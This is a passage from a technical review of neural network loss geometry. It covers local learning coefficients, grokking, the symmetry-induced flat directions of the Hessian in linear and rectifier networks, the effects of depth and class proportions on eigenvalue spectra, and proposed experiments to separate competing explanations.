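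Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and explains it as a shopping problem. For example, suppose the true function is zero and the network has one input, one output, ten tanh units and no biases. The ten input weights are the budget, and the items are the terms in the power series of tanh (x, x³, x⁵ and so on), each of which uses as many weights as its exponent. The first three terms use nine weights, and the remaining weight covers a seventh of the x⁷ term, so 2·lambda is at most about 3.14, although the network has 20 weights. A hundred units would cover exactly ten terms, so ten times as many weights only about triples the bound. The bound agrees with previously known coefficients for networks with one input, but it can be too high for networks with two or more.

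Graziani studied networks whose activation function is a power of its input. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of symmetry dimensions, and let r be the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function, which are the only directions the Hessian detects. If r equals d for all the best weights, 2·lambda equals d. If r is smaller than d at some solution, 2·lambda is at most (r + d)/2. For example, the loss w⁴ has d = 1 and r = 0, and its 2·lambda is 1/2.

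### Delayed generalisation

Some networks fit their training data early but predict new examples badly until much later in training, when test accuracy suddenly rises. Researchers call this grokking. Cullen and colleagues studied it in networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. The networks had 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs. Cullen and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient from training data alone. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved, although training accuracy hardly changed. They interpret the fall as a move from a complex, memorising solution to a simpler one.

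Their exact formulas don't establish this ordering. For a memorising solution in which only the output weights learn, the formula gives a lambda of at most 27,136. For a typical solution that uses all the hidden units, it gives 80,896, about half of the network's 162,816 weights. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first leaves the input weights fixed. Cullen and colleagues point out that lambda would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct units. But in their experiments, the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width learned the task.

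The trace of the Hessian followed the estimate until test accuracy levelled off, then rose while the estimate kept falling. Cullen and colleagues conclude that curvature alone does not measure complexity. Their evidence shows that the trace is not enough, but gamma might have fallen with the estimate, because it can fall while the trace rises if a few steep directions replace many shallower ones. Comparing the estimate with gamma/2 at matching settings would show whether the non-quadratic part of the loss matters here.

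### Limits, Bayes and gradient descent

One objection to lambda is that it describes a limit that real data sets may never approach. A direction whose averaged loss has curvature 10⁻¹² adds a full 1/2 to lambda, but with alpha = 1 it would take about 10¹² examples to determine it even halfway. Supporters can reply that the estimator leaves out such directions because it works at a finite temperature. Urdshals and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature sets the resolution at which the loss landscape is measured. But users then have to choose the resolution, just as users of N_eff have to choose z.

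The sampler may also be unreliable, because the theorems that guarantee its convergence make assumptions that neural networks may not satisfy. Lau and colleagues did obtain accurate estimates for deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients are known. Their estimates also moved in the direction they expected of a complexity measure when they changed the learning rate, batch size or momentum. These checks support comparisons at fixed settings more than they support the absolute values.

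A larger limitation is that Watanabe's theorems concern a posterior over all weights as the number of examples grows, whereas gradient descent follows a single path on a fixed data set. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solution gradient descent finds. However, Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update, and noisy training with a constant step size can resemble sampling from a tempered posterior. In a toy model that Chen and colleagues studied in 2023, the loss fell as the local coefficient rose, both when a Bayesian learner received more data and when gradient descent took more steps. The theory explains this pattern for the Bayesian learner but not for gradient descent, where it has only been observed.

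Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks, because their training can be solved exactly from suitable starting weights. Their loss can fall in steps, with a long plateau before each drop, and the conjecture is that complexity rises one step with each drop. But on each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. The volume of weights with a loss no more than ε above the saddle's therefore does not shrink to zero as ε does, so the local learning coefficient is undefined. The first task is to find a replacement for it.

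## Why so many directions are flat: symmetry and data

A low effective dimensionality can reflect a network's design as well as its training data. A direction in weight space can be flat for three reasons. The architecture may compute the same function at many settings of the weights. The inputs may hardly vary in some direction, like the difference between the two thermometers. Or there may be too few examples, which leaves at least k − n directions of a linear model exactly flat.

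More data would affect these cases differently. The table gives the average curvature of the summed misfit along one flat direction in each of three models, with noise variance 1.

| Model and direction | Cause of flatness | 1 example | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand weights of which only the sum matters; raise one, lower another | Architecture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two thermometers; raise one weight, lower the other | Inputs hardly differ | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
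| Two independent inputs of variance 1; direction that the first example leaves free | Too few examples | 0 | 99 | 9,999 |

The thousand-weight model stays flat on any data set, however large, so its flatness carries no information about the data. If the architecture accounts for most of a network's flat directions, a large gap between k and gamma mainly shows that k was a poor count even before training, and isn't evidence that training found a simple function.

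### How a symmetry makes a direction flat

A continuous symmetry is a way of moving the weights gradually without changing the loss. Suppose the weights follow such a path, with velocity v and acceleration a. The loss is constant along the path, so its second derivative is zero:

vᵀHv + gradient · a = 0

At an optimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the curvature vᵀHv is also zero. If the optimum is a minimum, H has no negative eigenvalues, so v must be an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero.

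The two-weight network w2·relu(w1·x) has a rescaling symmetry. At (1, 1), rescaling initially moves the weights in the direction (1, −1), along which the curvature is zero. At (0.5, 0.5), where training has not finished, the curvature in the same direction is 0.75, because a straight step leaves the curve w1·w2 = 0.25 and the gradient at this point is not zero. The Gauss–Newton matrix gives zero curvature in this direction at both points, since it depends only on how the outputs change to first order.

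Weight decay creates a similar discrepancy in gamma. With alpha = 0.1, the weights settle at about 0.95 each, where the gradient of the misfit is not zero. The misfit's curvature there along (1, −1) is exactly 0.1, the same as alpha, so the full Hessian adds half a parameter to gamma for a direction that no data could determine. The Gauss–Newton matrix adds nothing to gamma for this direction.

### Counting the flat directions of a linear network

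A linear network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs computes W2·W1·x, where W1 has N² entries and W2 has N·C. For any invertible N × N matrix M, replacing W1 with M·W1 and W2 with W2·M⁻¹ leaves the product W2·W1 unchanged. M has N² entries, so there are N² independent flat directions. The other N·C directions are curved, one for each entry of the product, provided the inputs vary in every direction and the weight matrices have full rank.

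With 20 inputs and 3 outputs, 400 of the 460 directions are flat and 60 are curved. Doubling the hidden layer to 40 units doubles the number of weights to 920 but still leaves 60 curved directions.

In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) write out the flat eigenvectors of such networks. This let them check whether nonlinear networks have the same flat directions, which they couldn't tell from the number of flat directions alone.

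### Rectifiers break most of the symmetries

A rectifier network keeps only 20 of the 400 symmetries in this example, those that rescale a single hidden unit. To see what happens to the other 380, Kühn and Rosenow used a leaky rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε. The network is linear at ε = 0 and an ordinary rectifier network at ε = 1. Kühn and Rosenow gave it the same weights as the "teacher" network that had generated the answers, so it fitted perfectly and the Hessian equalled the Gauss–Newton matrix.

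As ε rose, the 380 eigenvalues that were zero at ε = 0 grew in proportion to ε², and nearly all of them did so up to ε = 1. A step along one of these directions doesn't change the linear network's output, so it changes the leaky network's output only by an amount proportional to ε. Curvature depends on the square of that change, so at ε = 0.1 these curvatures are about a hundredth of their values for an ordinary rectifier (ε = 1).

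This breaking, which Kühn and Rosenow call weak, is weak in each direction separately but not in total. A rectifier is half a linear function plus half an absolute value. In their formula for Gaussian inputs, the two parts contribute separate terms to the Hessian with equal total curvature. The linear part has all its curvature in 60 directions. The absolute-value part produces three large extra eigenvalues, because rectifier outputs are never negative and so have a positive average. It spreads the rest of its curvature over hundreds of directions.

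These directions are therefore only nearly flat, and enough data would determine them. If the average loss has curvature 0.001 along one of them, 50,000 examples give h = 50, and the direction is 98% determined at alpha = 1. Only the 20 rescaling directions stay flat regardless of the amount of data.

### An image classifier with 410,880 weights

Kühn and Rosenow then trained a rectifier network on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and ten outputs. It classified 53% of test images correctly. This is normal for a plain fully connected network but far below what convolutional networks achieve, so the results may not hold for better classifiers.

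For comparison, they copied the trained weights into a network without rectifiers. They had rescaled the data so that the images' 100 directions of greatest variation had equal variance and the rest had much less. With 100 effective inputs and nine independent outputs (the ten class probabilities sum to 1), the linear network should have 900 curved directions. The remaining 409,980 form what they call the symmetry subspace, although some are flat because of the images rather than symmetry.

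The overlap measure is the squared length of the part of an eigenvector that lies in this subspace. It is 1 for an eigenvector entirely inside the subspace and 0 for one perpendicular to it. A random vector would score about 0.998 (409,980/410,880), so a flat eigenvector with an overlap near 1 is no evidence for the theory. The steep eigenvectors do test the theory, and the 900 steepest had overlaps close to zero, except for nine outliers.

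The 5,000 steepest eigenvectors covered 95% of the 900-dimensional curved subspace, whereas 5,000 random directions would cover about 1.2%. So the directions that matter most in the rectifier network are largely those that change the linear network's function. On images with their original variances, coverage was 88%, and the sharp change at the 900th eigenvector disappeared.

The causes of flatness can be counted separately here:

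- **Architecture.** It accounts for 383,232 of the linear network's flat directions. Most of these, 350,336, are changes to the first layer that the later layers cancel, because 128 hidden units feed only nine independent outputs.
- **Low input variance.** This accounts for another 26,748.
- **Too few examples.** This forces no flat directions, because the network has fewer weights than the 450,000 directions that CIFAR-10's training images could determine.

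By this count, the architecture produces 93% of the flat directions. But a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and nine independent outputs has 27,648 coefficients, and the low variance of most input directions reduces these to 900. The images therefore account for nearly all of the reduction in the number of functions the data can distinguish. The exact figure also depends on the choice to equalise 100 directions.

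Two smaller tests gave mixed support. In a teacher–student network with two hidden layers, the steepest eigenvectors had overlaps of about 0.2 instead of nearly zero, and the curvatures followed ε² less closely. In a small convolutional network, the 11 flattest eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the 11-dimensional subspace that the theory predicted. The random baseline was only 0.055, so the high overlap supports the theory. However, this network was linear, and the edges of the input, rather than a nonlinearity, broke the symmetry.

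### Symmetries of the curvature

Arjevani (2026) argues in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking* that weight symmetries explain too little. Arjevani investigates why the Hessian eigenvalues form groups in the small networks that Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained on clusters of points.

Symmetry can force eigenvalues to be equal. For example, if a two-dimensional bowl looks the same after a quarter turn, its two curvatures are equal. Arjevani finds a "reference" case close to the original problem, where the Hessian has symmetries of this sort. The original problem has these symmetries only approximately, so the eigenvalues that are equal in the reference case split into a group of similar ones.

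In one example, the data form two clusters, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and swapping the two input coordinates leaves their distribution unchanged. At certain optimal weights, a change to the first layer therefore has the same curvature as that change with its two columns swapped, even if the weights themselves lack this symmetry. Together with similar arguments, this implies that the non-zero eigenvalues come in equal pairs when the output layer has no biases. Restoring the biases makes the largest pair unequal, which gives the two large eigenvalues seen in 2016.

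With more clusters, the reference case replaces the random cluster centres with the nearest set of perpendicular ones. In that case, one eigenvalue occurs k − 1 times for k clusters, and it splits into k − 1 outliers when the centres return to their original positions. This would explain why the number of outliers grows with the number of classes. At the optimum Arjevani analyses, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero as k grows, which is 29 out of 1,800 for 15 clusters.

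Arjevani also rules out a shortage of examples as the general explanation, because the many near-zero eigenvalues remain when there are more examples than weights.

Rectifier networks can have many exactly flat directions. One example has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, for a total of 20,301 weights including biases. If the second hidden layer's incoming weights and biases are all positive, its units are always on and act linearly. The output depends on only one weighted sum of these units, so many combined weight changes cancel and leave the output unchanged. At almost every weight setting of this kind, the Hessian has at least 9,900 zero eigenvalues, whatever the data or loss, and the Gauss–Newton matrix has at least 10,200. The network's rescaling symmetries account for only 200 zero eigenvalues.

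This is consistent with Kühn and Rosenow, whose way of counting gives the same 10,200 for the Gauss–Newton matrix if one treats the second layer as linear. They include the symmetries that the network would have without its rectifiers, whereas Arjevani's 200 includes only those that the rectifier network has everywhere.

Some measured flatness may also come from the software. Programs usually compute second derivatives one example at a time, and a rectifier's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its corner. They therefore miss the curvature that the expected loss gains because changing the weights moves the corner past some of the inputs. Arjevani's example is the average of relu(x − w) for a standard Gaussian x. Its curvature at w = 0 is about 0.40, but the usual calculation gives zero. The Gauss–Newton matrix doesn't have this problem.

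### Depth and class proportions

In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) proved that a gap between large and small eigenvalues can appear even when the inputs have equal variance in every direction. Researchers have often attributed the gap to inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. The proof covers linear networks of L layers, with a target function that passes on r input directions with equal strength and ignores the rest. If the layers start with matching weights, the non-zero eigenvalues end up in two clusters, with those in one cluster L times as large as those in the other.

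This is because all L layers can change how the network maps one active direction to another, and their curvatures add up, whereas only one layer can connect an active direction to an inactive one. With four layers, ten inputs, ten units in every layer and r = 3, the upper cluster has 9 eigenvalues, the lower cluster has 42, and the other 349 eigenvalues are zero.

A factor of four is small compared with the six orders of magnitude that Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model. An eigenvalue equal to z adds 0.5 to N_eff, and one four times as large adds 0.8. So although depth can separate the curved directions into groups, the 349 flat directions in this model affect the count much more.

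Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, found that class proportions matter as well. For a linear network that fits every label under squared error, with inputs of variance 1 and matching layers, the largest eigenvalue of the averaged loss is

L × (share of the largest class)^(1 − 1/L)

With two layers and ten equal classes, this eigenvalue is 0.63. If one class makes up half the examples, its eigenvalue is 1.41. For a rare class with a share of 0.001, it is 0.06, so a count with a fixed z may largely leave out what the network has learned about that class.

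Class proportions had a similar effect in a network with tanh units and ordinary starting weights. But with raw images, whose variance is uneven, the relationship between the largest class and the largest eigenvalue became inconsistent. Deng and colleagues prove that a gap doesn't require uneven inputs, but this result suggests that uneven inputs can strongly affect the spectrum.

Singh and colleagues also state that a deep linear network has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as the square of its narrowest layer's width. For a network with 20 inputs and 3 outputs, that limit would be 9, but data can determine all 60 entries of the network's product matrix. Their eigenvalue formula gives the missing eigenvalues if it includes pairs in which one singular value is zero. These eigenvalues are the same kind as those in Deng and colleagues' lower cluster.

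### Hessian rank as a count

If the architecture makes many directions exactly flat, one could count the remaining ones with the rank of the Hessian. The rank doesn't require choosing a value of z, and it doesn't change when the weights are rescaled at an optimum.

Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025) examined this count in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, using the expected loss over Gaussian inputs. For linear networks, the rank equals the number of inputs, which matches N·C for C = 1. They argue that the rank also works as an effective number of parameters when the hidden units compute polynomials. For example, if each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs' squares and pairwise products. With 20 inputs there are 210 such terms, so the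 rank can't exceed 210, even with 100 hidden units and 2,100 weights.

With the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, as the activation, the Hessian always had full rank in their experiments, so by this measure every weight counts. But the rank, like the learning coefficient, counts a direction fully however small its curvature. For smooth networks, it can therefore be a poor guide to how many directions a real data set determines.

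### Separating the explanations

Kühn and Rosenow attribute the near-zero eigenvalues mainly to symmetries that the linear version of a network would have with any data. Arjevani attributes the grouping of eigenvalues to symmetries that often involve the data as well. Each could be right about a different part of the spectrum, so a test of the two explanations would have to vary the nonlinearity and the data independently.

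To test Kühn and Rosenow's explanation against Arjevani's, one could train small networks on clusters of points, with more examples than weights so that a shortage of data doesn't force any directions to be flat. The hidden units could mix a linear function with GELU, a smooth relative of the rectifier. Arjevani found that replacing rectifiers with GELU removes the extra zero eigenvalues that come from always-on units. If Kühn and Rosenow are right, the near-zero curvatures should grow roughly as the square of the GELU share wherever the cluster centres are, and their eigenvectors should stay close to the linear network's symmetry subspace. If Arjevani is right, moving the centres away from a symmetric arrangement should split groups of equal eigenvalues even when the GELU share stays fixed.

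To test whether symmetry or the data makes a direction flat, one could move a trained network's weights along a flat eigenvector and measure the predictions on inputs unlike the training data, such as images of pure noise. An exact symmetry of the architecture would leave all of these predictions unchanged. If the direction is flat only because the training images hardly vary in some respect, or because there are too few of them, predictions on some of the noise images should change.
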